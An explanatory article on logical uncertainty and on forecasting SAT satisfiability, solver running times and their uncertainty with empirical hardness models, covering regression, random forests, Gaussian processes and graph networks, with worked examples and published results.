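# Machine-learned prediction of satisfiability, solver runtime and program outputs

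## How can a fact that is already settled be uncertain?

Machine-learned prediction of computations uses statistical models to forecast what a computation will yield, or how long it will take, without carrying it out. The forecasts here concern whether a logical formula can be made true, how long a solver (a program that searches for the answer) will run, and what a piece of code will print. Logic already fixes all of these answers, and the forecaster is uncertain only because nobody has yet done the computation. Uncertainty about something that known facts determine, but that would take too much computation to find out, is called logical uncertainty.

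A small formula illustrates it. Let a, b, c and d each be true or false, and ask whether some choice makes all five of these conditions hold at once:

(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or c), (not c or d), (not c or not d)

None of the 16 choices works. Either a or b must be true, and each forces c to be true. Once c is true, d would have to be both true and false.

The output of a short program can also be uncertain in this way. Suppose a program starts with n = 27 and, until n is 1, replaces it with n/2 if it is even and with 3n + 1 if it is odd. It then prints the number of replacements, which is 111, with n reaching a maximum of 9,232 along the way. Someone who has not run the program might reasonably put the chance that it prints an odd number at about one half, although nothing in the program is random.

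### Logical omniscience

Probability theory usually describes uncertainty about the state of the world, such as what lies behind a door, but people can also be uncertain about the result of a computation they haven't run. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a programmer choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular dataset. Quicksort is usually faster, but the only way to be sure about this dataset is to run both, which defeats the purpose of choosing. Mathematicians make similar guesses. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about one tenth. Before anyone has tried dividing a large number N, Yuan gives it a probability of about 1/ln N of being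 prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Taken strictly, the axioms of probability forbid these numbers. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state the standard requirement for probabilities over sentences of logic. An assignment P is coherent, relative to some set of axioms, if

- P(φ) = 1 for every sentence φ that the axioms prove, and
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true.

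A step-by-step record of the run of the program above is a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that it prints 111. A coherent reasoner who accepts those axioms must therefore give probability 1 to "it prints 111" and 0 to "it prints 112", even before running the program. The same holds however long the record is, even for a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to stop. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Such a reasoner can give a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

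The probability axioms still require omniscience without the explicit clause about theorems. Yuan's version requires only that a trivial truth get probability 1, that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and that probabilities add up in the usual way. But given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable sentence is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must also get probability 1.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out two serious arguments for the demand. The first is the Dutch book argument. A person with credence (degree of belief) 0.4 that the five conditions above can hold together should be willing to pay 39 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if they can. The conditions contradict each other, so the person loses the bet in every logically possible world. The second argument concerns accuracy. In every logically possible world, a credence of 0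 in that claim is closer to the truth than 0.4.

Yet the conclusion is hard to accept as advice. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and must test Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The student is surely not irrational for being unsure at the start, or for growing more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Pettigrew adopts a solution that the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. Both arguments compare outcomes across only the logically possible worlds. Hacking replaced these with the "personally possible" worlds, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. Until the student finishes the table, this set still includes a world in which Peirce's Law fails, so a credence below 1 no longer guarantees a loss in every world in the set. Working through a proof rules out worlds, just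 as looking behind a door does. On this view, omniscience remains the standard for an ideal agent with no limits on computation.

This makes intermediate credences permissible but leaves them almost unconstrained. For someone who has ruled out neither answer, 0.01 and 0.99 are as safe from a Dutch book as 0.5. We need another way to tell good guesses from bad ones, and the natural candidate is frequency. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that if a question belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, a quick answer should be close to 0.25. Their main example is the first digit of a power of 3 so large that writing it as a tower of exponents takes more than seven trillion threes. About 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1 (the exact share is log₁₀ 2). If there is no time to compute more, 0.301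 seems the only reasonable credence that this one does too.

Formal theories describe what such a reasoner should believe. Logical induction, for example, requires that no efficient bettor can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. Optimal polynomial-time estimators define a best guess relative to what fast algorithms can achieve. Applied work began separately from these theories. The field of probabilistic numerics treats the result of a numerical calculation, such as an integral, as unknown and reports a probability distribution for it along with the estimate. Satisfiability and program outputs, by contrast, are discrete. A formula either has a satisfying assignment or does not, so there are no intermediate values for an approximation to converge on.

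### Satisfiability, solvers and the threshold

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment to its variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is usually written as a list of clauses, and an assignment satisfies it by making every clause true. A clause joins literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The five conditions at the start are clauses of two literals each. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals on three different variables, so it excludes exactly one of the eight ways to set them. For example, "x or not y or z" fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false.

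With n variables there are 2^n assignments, about 10^30 for n = 100, which is too many to try. Solvers do better in two ways. A complete solver, given enough time, either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. A typical one picks a value for a variable, works out what that value forces (as c forced d above), and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A local-search solver starts with a value for every variable and flips them one at a time, trying to reduce the number of clauses that fail. It can find a satisfying assignment very quickly, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

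SAT and 3-SAT are both NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for solving every formula of either kind would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. It was still open on 25 November 2026, when Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described a public attempt to settle it with a fleet of AI agents. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual formulas are easy to solve.

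To study typical formulas, researchers need an instance distribution, that is, a random process or a collection from which the problems come. The standard one is uniform random 3-SAT. For each clause, Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, chooses three distinct variables uniformly at random and negates each with probability one half. What matters most is then the ratio of clauses to variables. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with m clauses the expected number of satisfying assignments is

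2^n × (7/8)^m

The expected number of satisfying assignments tends to zero once m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. Above that ratio, almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The actual change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable happens at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with an enormous number of satisfying assignments keep the average high.

The satisfiability threshold is the ratio of clauses to variables at which half of the random formulas are satisfiable, and for 3-SAT it is about 4.26. As formulas get larger, the fraction that are satisfiable drops more steeply around the threshold. Ehud Friedgut proved that the drop becomes arbitrarily sharp, but not that its location converges as the number of variables grows. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts that Carenini resolved this question for every clause size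 in 2026, and that OpenAI did so shortly afterwards with an internal AI model. Some twenty years earlier, physicists had predicted a value of about 4.267 for 3-SAT. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, have now proved that the threshold is no higher than 4.26678429403, which is consistent with that prediction. The proven lower bounds are much weaker, and by Vorobyev's account, analyses of search algorithms guarantee satisfiability only up to a ratio of 3.52.

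Panchenko (2026) shows in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* that, at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold, even the best assignment for a large random formula violates a number of clauses that grows in proportion to the number of variables.

Satisfiability is easy to predict far from the threshold and hard to predict at it. Nearly every large random formula with 3 clauses per variable is satisfiable, and nearly none with 6 is, so counting clauses and variables is enough to predict the answer. At the threshold, a formula with the same counts is as likely to be satisfiable as not, and a better prediction has to use how its particular clauses fit together. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) notes that the random formulas that take longest to solve, on average, also lie around the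 threshold. An accurate prediction that takes little compute would therefore save the most work there.

### How to score a credence

Judging a forecaster requires a collection of cases. A credence of 0.7 that a formula is satisfiable is compatible with either result, so a single formula cannot show whether the credence was a good one.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. The base rate is the share of cases in the collection for which the answer is yes, and sharpness is how far the stated probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighted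 by the number of forecasts in each bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose ten formulas come from near the threshold and five of them are satisfiable. One forecaster gives every formula a 50% chance of being satisfiable. This matches the actual proportion, so the calibration is perfect and the expected calibration error is zero. Every forecast differs from its outcome by 0.5, so the Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25.

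Another forecaster has found some clue in the formulas and gives 80% to five of them and 20% to the other five. Four of the formulas given 80% turn out to be satisfiable, and one of those given 20%. The calibration is again perfect. Eight forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so the Brier score is

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Both forecasters have an expected calibration error of zero, but only the one with the clue has any information about individual formulas. Anyone who knows the base rate can achieve perfect calibration by always forecasting it. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless we also know how sharp its forecasts are, or how its Brier score compares with that of the base rate.

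Sharpness without calibration has a price too. Suppose the forecaster with the clue sorted the formulas in the same way but said 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%. The expected calibration error would rise to 0.19 and the Brier score to about 0.196, which is still better than the constant 50% but worse than the honest version. The reason lies in a short piece of algebra. If a share q of a group of formulas is satisfiable and the forecaster gives each of them probability p, the average score in the group is

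q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating never improves the average score. The term q(1 − q) depends on how well the forecaster has sorted the formulas into groups. It is 0.25 for a group that is half satisfiable, 0.16 for one that is 80% or 20% satisfiable, and zero for one whose answers are all the same. A solver that has finished running on all ten formulas can sort them perfectly, so it scores 0.

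With five formulas in a bin, the observed share can only be a multiple of 20%, so real evaluations need far more cases. The expected calibration error also depends on where the bins begin and end, and overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same bin can cancel out. The Brier score avoids both of these problems because it doesn't use bins.

### Three computations to forecast

The three prediction tasks have different kinds of answer. A solver's running time is a number that often varies by orders of magnitude between formulas of the same size. Satisfiability is yes or no. For a program, the answer is whatever it prints, and the credence scored is usually the model's confidence that its prediction is correct.

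All three are good test cases for logical uncertainty because running the computation reveals the right answer. A solver can check a forecast about a formula with 200 variables, whereas nobody will ever be able to check the credence of 0.301 in the first digit of that enormous power of 3. A researcher can generate a hundred thousand such formulas, have a model state a probability for each, and compare those probabilities with the solver's results. But when a solver runs out of time, the researcher learns only that the running time exceeds the cutoff, and may not learn whether the formula is satisfiable. Forecasts would be most useful for computations that take too long to finish, but those are also the hardest forecasts to test.

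## How is a solver's running time predicted before it runs?

A solver can finish one formula in under a second and still be running after an hour on another of the same size. An empirical hardness model predicts the running time from properties of the formula that are quick to compute. Researchers fit the model to records of earlier runs, so they don't need a theory of what makes a formula hard.

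The method comes from research on auctions. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and the auctioneer has to find the set of bids that raises the most money without selling anything twice. Suppose the bids are $6 for A and B together, $4 for A, $4 for B and C together, and $1 for C. The best choice is the two $4 bids, even though the $6 bid is the highest. The problem is NP-complete in general, but many auctions of realistic size are easy to solve, and it was not clear which ones.

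In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham used regression to relate the properties of an auction to the time a solver takes to find the winning bids. In *Empirical Hardness Models*, they explain why the existing approach did not help. Researchers studying random 3-SAT had varied the ratio of clauses to variables and found that the slowest formulas lie near the satisfiability threshold. But an auction always has a permissible set of winning bids, so there is no such threshold, and the programs that generate test auctions have many parameters instead of one. In 2004, with two more colleagues, the three researchers applied their regression method to random SAT formulas.

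*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) was the most thorough comparison of its time, covering 11 algorithms and 35 instance distributions. It included satisfiability, the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers).

### Building the model

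For satisfiability, the construction goes like this:

1. Collect formulas from the distribution of interest, such as random 3-SAT or a set of hardware verification problems.
2. Run the solver on each formula and record the time, stopping any run that reaches a limit such as one hour.
3. Compute the features of each formula, which are numbers such as its count of variables.
4. Replace each running time by its logarithm.
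5. Fit a regression that predicts the logarithm from the features.
6. Test the regression on formulas that played no part in the fitting.

For the last step, Hutter and colleagues split the formulas into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it on the other nine. Like most earlier studies, they recorded any run that reached the time limit as having taken exactly that long, which understates the true time.

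The solver can be a black box, since the method uses only its running times, but the resulting model applies to that solver alone. Any regression predicts the same running time for two formulas with identical features, so if their actual times differ, there will be some error that only better features can remove.

The logarithm in step 4 is needed because running times vary so much. On a mixture of formulas from the international SAT competitions, the running times of the popular solver Minisat spanned almost six orders of magnitude. If the regression used raw seconds, a 10% error on a 3,000-second run (300 seconds) would count for more than a prediction of 100 seconds for a run that took one second. On a logarithmic scale, the error depends only on the ratio between the predicted and actual times.

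Suppose the model predicts a running time of 2.0 in log10 seconds, which is 100 seconds, and the true value is 2.5, or about 316 seconds. The prediction is too low by a factor of 10^0.5, about 3.2. If the true value were 1.5, or about 32 seconds, the prediction would be too high by the same factor. An error of 0.5 can be the difference between 0.1 and 0.32 seconds, which hardly matters, or between 1,000 and 3,160 seconds, which may.

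The usual summary of such errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 0.5 can result if every forecast is off by a factor of 3.2, or if three forecasts in four are exactly right and the fourth is off by a factor of ten.

### What the features measure

Hutter and colleagues used 138 features for SAT. They first simplified each formula with a standard preprocessing program and sorted the features into four classes by how long each takes to compute.

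| Group | What the features describe | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Numbers of variables and clauses, before and after simplification | Trivial or cheap |
| Graphs | How many clauses each variable appears in, which variables share a clause, how tightly the clauses cluster | Mostly expensive |
| Balance | Positive against negative literals, in each clause and for each variable | Cheap for clauses, expensive for variables |
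| Closeness to Horn form | Share of clauses with at most one positive literal | Expensive |
| Linear-programming relaxation | The solution when variables may take fractional values | Moderate |
| Tree-search probes | How soon a search meets contradictions, and how many values it forces | Cheap or expensive |
| Local-search probes | Progress of two local-search solvers in two seconds each | Cheap |
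| Clause-learning probes | Number and length of the new clauses that a solver derives in two seconds | Cheap |
| Survey propagation | Estimates of whether each variable is forced to be true, forced to be false or free | Moderate |
| Timing | How long the other groups took to compute | No extra cost |

The five-clause formula from the previous section shows what some of these are:

(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or c), (not c or d), (not c or not d)

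The formula has four variables and five clauses, with five positive and five negative literals. The variable c appears in four clauses and each of the others in two. Every clause except (a or b) is a Horn clause, meaning it has at most one positive literal. Formulas with only Horn clauses are easy to solve, so a formula with mostly Horn clauses might be easier too.

The linear-programming relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause (not a or c) then becomes the inequality (1 − a) + c ≥ 1. Setting all four variables to ½ satisfies all five inequalities, so the relaxed problem has a solution even though the formula has none. The features describe the solution a linear-programming solver finds, for example the share of variables with whole-number values.

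A tree-search probe is more informative about this formula. Whichever value the variable a takes, the clauses force a contradiction without further choices, so the search tree has two leaves, each at depth one.

Large trees can't be explored this way, but Donald Knuth showed how to estimate their size from random probes. A probe makes random choices until it reaches a contradiction. If that takes d choices, the probe's estimate is 2^d leaves. Because a probe reaches any particular leaf at depth d with probability 2^−d, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the number of leaves. According to Hutter and colleagues, Knuth's estimate is very useful for predicting how long complete solvers take on unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas. This makes sense, because on those formulas the solver has to close every branch. On a satisfiable formula it can stop as soon as it finds a satisfying assignment,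 which may happen early or late.

Of the 138 features, 47 come from briefly running a solver on the formula, so the forecast relies partly on doing a little of the computation. The probing solver can be of a different type from the one whose running time it helps predict. For example, local-search probes often help predict the running time of tree-search solvers.

On the industrial formulas, the "trivial" and "cheap" features together took 24 seconds to compute on average. Adding the "moderate" features raised the average to 85 seconds, and the full set took 231. Minisat itself needed 1,146 seconds on average, so computing even the full set usually took much less time than running the solver. But on at least one industrial formula, the full set took about 6,000 seconds, well over the solver's one-hour limit. On a set of software verification formulas, running the solver was faster than predicting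 its running time, because Minisat needed only 0.89 seconds on average, while the cheap features took 4.9 seconds and the full set 59.

The features that are slow to compute added little accuracy. With random forests (explained below), the numbers of variables and clauses alone gave an RMSE of 0.94 for Minisat on industrial formulas. Adding the features that are quick to compute reduced this to 0.57, and the full set reduced it to 0.52. On random formulas, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.38 with the quick features and to 0.37 with the full set. Earlier studies by the same group had found that five to ten well-chosen features often give predictions as accurate as those from the full set.

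### Ridge regression, Gaussian processes and random forests

Ridge regression forecasts the logarithm of the running time as a weighted sum of the features. If formula i has features x_i and log running time y_i, the method chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² + ε Σ_j w_j²

The first term is the squared error on the training formulas. The second penalises large weights, which could otherwise arise when several features carry nearly the same information. The exact solution is w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X holds the features of one formula and I is the identity matrix.

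A weighted sum can't express interactions, such as the number of clauses mattering more when the clauses are short. Researchers therefore add quadratic terms, which are products of two features (including each feature multiplied by itself). Because 138 features give 9,591 such products, Hutter and colleagues first selected 30 features, adding at each step the one that most reduced the error on held-out data. They then formed the products of these 30 and selected up to 20 terms in the same way. The 2002 auction study had tried several more elaborate methods before settling on a similar procedure.

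Gaussian process regression compares the new formula with those in the training set. The most common measure of similarity between two formulas with features x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

This similarity equals 1 when all the features match and falls towards 0 as they diverge, with λ_j setting how much feature j matters. The forecast is a weighted combination of the log running times in the training set, with weights computed from these similarities. The method also gives a variance for each forecast. Its main drawback is that exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training runs, so the comparison used an approximation built around 300 of them.

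A random forest consists of regression trees. Each tree sorts formulas into groups by a series of yes/no questions about their features, such as whether the ratio of clauses to variables is above 4.1. The fitting procedure picks each question so that the log running times in the two groups it creates are as close as possible to their group averages. The tree's prediction for a new formula is the average log running time of the final group the formula falls into. A single tree can change drastically when the training data change slightly, so a forest averages the predictions of many different trees. Hutter and colleagues used ten trees and considered only a random half of the features when choosing each question.

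The table gives the RMSE of each method in log10 seconds for four sets of SAT formulas and one set of auctions. The neural network is small, with a single hidden layer, and CPLEX is a commercial solver for mixed integer programming.

| Problems and solver | Ridge | Gaussian process | Neural network | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT, Minisat | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
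| Industrial SAT, Minisat | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All competition SAT, Minisat | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Satisfiable random SAT, tnm (local search) | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Auctions, CPLEX | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

For Minisat, the forest's RMSE corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on random formulas and 3.3 on industrial ones. Running times on the random formulas are probably harder to predict than they appear. The average recorded time was 2,497 seconds with a limit of 3,600, so many runs must have come close to the limit or hit it. When a run hit the limit, a prediction of about an hour counts as correct even if the solver would have needed a week. For tnm, a local-search solver, the factor is about 7.6. Local-search solvers make random choices, so some of that error may be due to chance, which no feature of the formula could predict.

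Forests were the best method on every SAT benchmark. Hutter and colleagues attribute their success on mixed collections to the way trees divide the data, which lets a tree fit one pattern to large, easy verification problems and another to small, hard random ones. In the other methods, the fit for one kind is influenced more by data from the other. Forests are also less prone to extreme errors on unusual formulas, because their forecasts are averages of running times in the training data and can never exceed the longest of those. A ridge regression has no such bound, and on one very varied set of integer programs a few absurd forecasts pushed its RMSE to 270 million. However, the bound also makes a forest underestimate the running time of any formula that takes longer than all those it was trained on.

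Forests lost their advantage on uniform collections. Ridge regression and Gaussian processes did slightly better on the auctions and on randomly generated travelling salesperson problems.

### Forecasts for settings nobody has tried

Most solvers have parameters that control how they search, and changing them can alter the running time as much as switching to another solver. SPEAR, an industrial SAT solver, has 26 parameters. Even if each numerical parameter is limited to between three and eight values, there are about 8 × 10^17 configurations, far too many to test. But the regression can use the settings as inputs alongside the features of the formula.

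Hutter and colleagues ran the solver SPEAR with 1,000 random configurations on hardware and software verification formulas, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. They set aside half of the configurations and half of the formulas for testing, and trained models on 10,000 random configuration-formula pairs from the other halves. On a combined set of both kinds of formula, a random forest predicted the base-10 logarithm of running time with an RMSE of 0.38 for new configurations on formulas from the training half. The RMSE rose to 0.45 when the formulas were also new, which corresponds to an error of about a factor of 2.8 in running time. Ridge regression had an RMSE of 0.65 on the same task.

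The difference in RMSE understates how much better the trees did. On this set, their predictions reflected which configurations worked well on which formulas. The other methods only separated hard formulas from easy ones and predicted nearly the same time for every configuration on a given formula, even on pairings from the training halves. Such a model would be almost useless for choosing settings, despite its moderate overall error.

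Collecting all the data for these experiments, which also covered CPLEX, took more than 60 years of processor time. Using the method takes far less, because on most of the problem sets a few hundred runs were enough for a correlation of at least 0.9 between predicted and actual log running times. With each run limited to 300 seconds, 150 runs take at most 12.5 hours on one machine.

### Using a guess about satisfiability

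How long a complete solver takes depends heavily on whether the formula is satisfiable, because only unsatisfiable formulas force it to close every branch. In the 2004 study of random formulas, models were simpler and more accurate when trained on only satisfiable or only unsatisfiable formulas. However, nobody knows which model to use until a solver has finished.

In 2007, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, proposed estimating the probability of satisfiability first. Their model has three parts. A classifier computes a probability s that the formula is satisfiable, using 84 features. Two ridge regressions, one trained on satisfiable formulas and one on unsatisfiable ones, each forecast the log running time from the same features. The final forecast is a weighted average,

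forecast = g × (satisfiable model) + (1 − g) × (unsatisfiable model)

where the weight g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features and on s. Suppose the satisfiable model forecasts 1 in log10 seconds (10 seconds), the unsatisfiable model forecasts 3 (1,000 seconds), and g is 0.7. The result is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, or about 40 seconds. Neither model considers 40 seconds the likeliest time. It is a compromise between two quite different possibilities.

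The equation resembles a basic law of probability, by which the expected log running time equals the probability that the formula is satisfiable times the expected value if it is, plus the probability that it is not times the expected value in that case. The right weight would be s if the two regressions gave those expected values exactly, but they don't, and using the wrong regression can greatly increase the error. For the solver satelite on problems about completing Latin squares (grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column), using the satisfiable model for every formula gave an RMSE of 1.493, while using the unsatisfiable model for every formula gave 0.683. So it is safer to give more weight to the unsatisfiable model even when the classifier puts the probability of satisfiability slightly above one half. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted g to the training data, as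 an estimate of which regression will be more accurate on the formula at hand.

They compared the hierarchical model with a single regression trained on all the formulas and with an imaginary oracle that always picks the more accurate of the two specialised regressions. The table shows the RMSE for one solver on each of four collections.

| Formulas | Solver | Single model | Hierarchical model | Oracle |
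|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, ratios from 3.26 to 5.26 | satz | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.329 |
| Random 3-SAT at the threshold | satz | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.343 |
| Latin squares | satelite | 0.426 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Graph colouring | zchaff | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.657 |

The hierarchical model's benefit depended on the classifier. The model closed about three quarters of the gap between the single model and the oracle on random formulas with a wide range of ratios, where satisfiability is usually easy to guess, and about 9% at the threshold. It was never significantly worse than the single model and needed no additional features.

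A further test on the Latin squares confirmed that the estimate of whether a formula is satisfiable improves the model's forecast of how long the solver will take. Without this estimate, s, combining two regressions was only slightly better than using a single one. For satelite, forecasts of the running time were also more accurate when the classifier was confident, with s close to 0 or 1.

### Graph networks

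All of the models described so far depend on features that experts designed by hand. A message-passing network can instead work from the formula itself. It represents the formula as a graph, for instance with a node for each variable and each clause and an edge wherever a variable appears in a clause. It then repeatedly exchanges vectors along the edges and combines the results into a prediction.

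*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared such networks with random forests and with XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its collection contains 107,866 formulas from competitions, other benchmark sets and several generators. The tree-based methods used an updated set of hand-designed features from 2024, while the networks received only the structure of the graph.

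On formulas with up to 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, the best network predicted running times more accurately than the forest for all four solvers with reported results. For Kissat, the winner of the 2024 SAT Competition, the network had an RMSE of 0.51 in log10 seconds, compared with 0.65 for the forest and 0.64 for XGBoost. An error of 0.51 corresponds to a factor of about 3.2 in running time, and 0.65 to a factor of about 4.5. For two related solvers, BreakIDKissat and AMSAT, the network had RMSEs of 0.58 and 0.61, and the forest 0.68 and 0.74. As far as Stoll and colleagues know, no earlier method had outperformed the hand-designed features at predicting running times.

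The advantage depends heavily on the choice of network. Five types of network and three ways of drawing the graph gave 14 working combinations, and only two beat the forest for Kissat. The combination that did best for the first three solvers scored 0.86 on the fourth, KissatMABDC, where the forest scored 0.70 and a simpler network 0.64. Choosing the best of 14 after seeing the test results somewhat overstates the networks' performance, but the gap of 0.14 for Kissat is large compared with the variation of about 0.02 between training runs.

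These errors are not comparable with those of Hutter and colleagues, because *GraphBench* counts a run that reaches the time limit as taking ten times the limit. A prediction that such a run finishes just within the limit is therefore off by a full unit on the log10 scale.

Formula size is the main obstacle for the networks, which ran out of memory on larger formulas even on an H100, a data-centre processor. The industrial formulas in the 2012 comparison averaged 111,000 variables and 689,000 clauses, far more than the networks could handle. For the collections that include larger formulas, Stoll and colleagues report results only for the tree-based methods, which had errors of 0.62 to 0.64 for Kissat, about the same as on small formulas.

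## Can a running-time forecast say how sure it is, and does acting on it pay?

The forecasts in the previous section were single numbers. A forecast can instead give a probability for every possible running time, which is useful for deciding how long to wait or which solver to run.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the solver, because many solvers make random choices. These choices depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A solver's runtime distribution is the spread of its running times on one formula when only the seed changes. Hutter, Hamadi and colleagues note in *Performance Prediction and Automated Tuning of Randomized and Parametric Algorithms* that two runs that differ only in their seeds can easily differ in running time by a factor of ten.

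Suppose that with seeds 1 to 5 a solver takes 38, 5, 74, 21 and 13 seconds on the same formula. A sensible forecast for seed 6 would cover roughly the same range. But the random number generator is a deterministic program, so the formula and the seed fix how many steps the solver takes. It will take about 74 seconds every time it runs with seed 3. The uncertainty about seed 6 is therefore logical uncertainty. People treat it as chance because nobody knows how to work out the running time from the seed without running the solver, and the results for other seeds are the best guide.

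For a new formula, there are no runs from which to estimate the solver's runtime distribution. The formula and the solver determine that distribution, and the formula's features can help predict it.

Hutter and colleagues used ridge regression to predict how long SAPS, a local-search solver, takes on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables and various ratios of clauses to variables. The RMSE, in log10 seconds, was 0.35 for a single run per formula, 0.20 for the median of 10 runs, and 0.17 for the median of 100 or 1,000 runs. Squared errors from independent sources add up, and 0.17² is about a quarter of 0.35², so roughly three quarters of the squared error on single runs came from the random seed and the rest from what the model missed about the formula.

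A deterministic solver is like a randomised one with a fixed seed. Renaming the variables doesn't change the problem, but it can greatly change a deterministic solver's running time. Features that don't depend on the names cannot predict that change.

### A variance for each forecast

The simplest way to predict a whole distribution is to assume its shape. Running times of good local-search solvers are often close to exponential, and an exponential distribution is fully determined by its median m. The probability that a run takes longer than t is then 2^(−t/m). With a median of 20 seconds, one run in ten finishes within about 3 seconds and one in ten takes more than 66. Hutter and colleagues checked this against 1,000 runs of SAPS on each of two Latin-square problems. The predicted curve fitted almost perfectly on the harder problem but was less accurate on the easier one, because running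 times on easy formulas usually vary less than an exponential distribution implies.

In the notation of the previous section, where k measures the similarity of two formulas, the variance of a Gaussian process forecast for a new formula is

1 + σ² − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

Here k* lists the similarities between the new formula and the training formulas, K holds the similarities among the training formulas, and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The last term is the amount by which similar training formulas reduce the variance. With a single training formula and σ² = 0.1, the variance is 1.1 for a new formula that has nothing in common with it, 0.87 at a similarity of 0.5, and 0.19 if all the features match.

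Hutter and colleagues devised a different method for random forests in their 2012 comparison. Each tree places the formula in a group and gives the average and variance of that group's log running times. The variance of the forest's forecast is the average of the trees' variances plus the variance of their averages. Suppose two trees predict 1.0 and 2.0, each with a variance of 0.04. The forest then predicts 1.5 with a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, or a standard deviation of 0.54. If both trees had predicted 1.5, the standard deviation would be 0.2.

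To score such forecasts, researchers use the log likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value, averaged over the test formulas. Higher is better. For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a true value y scores

−ln(σ√(2π)) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

This measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecast that is off by 0.5 scores −0.73 if σ is 0.5, but −47.9 if σ is 0.05.

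Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2013) report the scores in *Online Appendix for AIJ Article “Algorithm Runtime Prediction”*, the supplement to that comparison. The forest beat the approximate Gaussian process on 34 of the 35 combinations of solver and problem set. The last column of the table adds a baseline, calculated from the published errors, that keeps the forest's point forecasts but gives every formula the same standard deviation, the forest's RMSE.

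| Problems and solver | Gaussian process | Random forest | Forest with fixed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT, Minisat | −1.12 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Industrial SAT, Minisat | −5.72 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| Satisfiable random SAT, tnm | −4.65 | −1.32 | −1.29 |
| Auctions, CPLEX | −8.52 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
| Travelling salesperson, Concorde | −34.47 | −0.66 | −0.62 |

For Minisat, the forest beats the baseline, so its variances help to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. Part of this advantage may come from the time limit, because at least half of the runs on random formulas reached it, and their identical recorded times are easy to forecast with confidence. In the other three rows, the forest's variances are no better than a single fixed variance.

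The Gaussian process forecasts for Concorde are an extreme case. They put the problems in nearly the right order, and their rank correlation with the true times was 0.88, slightly better than the forest's 0.86. Their RMSE was 0.42, or a factor of 2.6. Yet their score near −34 is what one would expect if they had typically given a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 12%.

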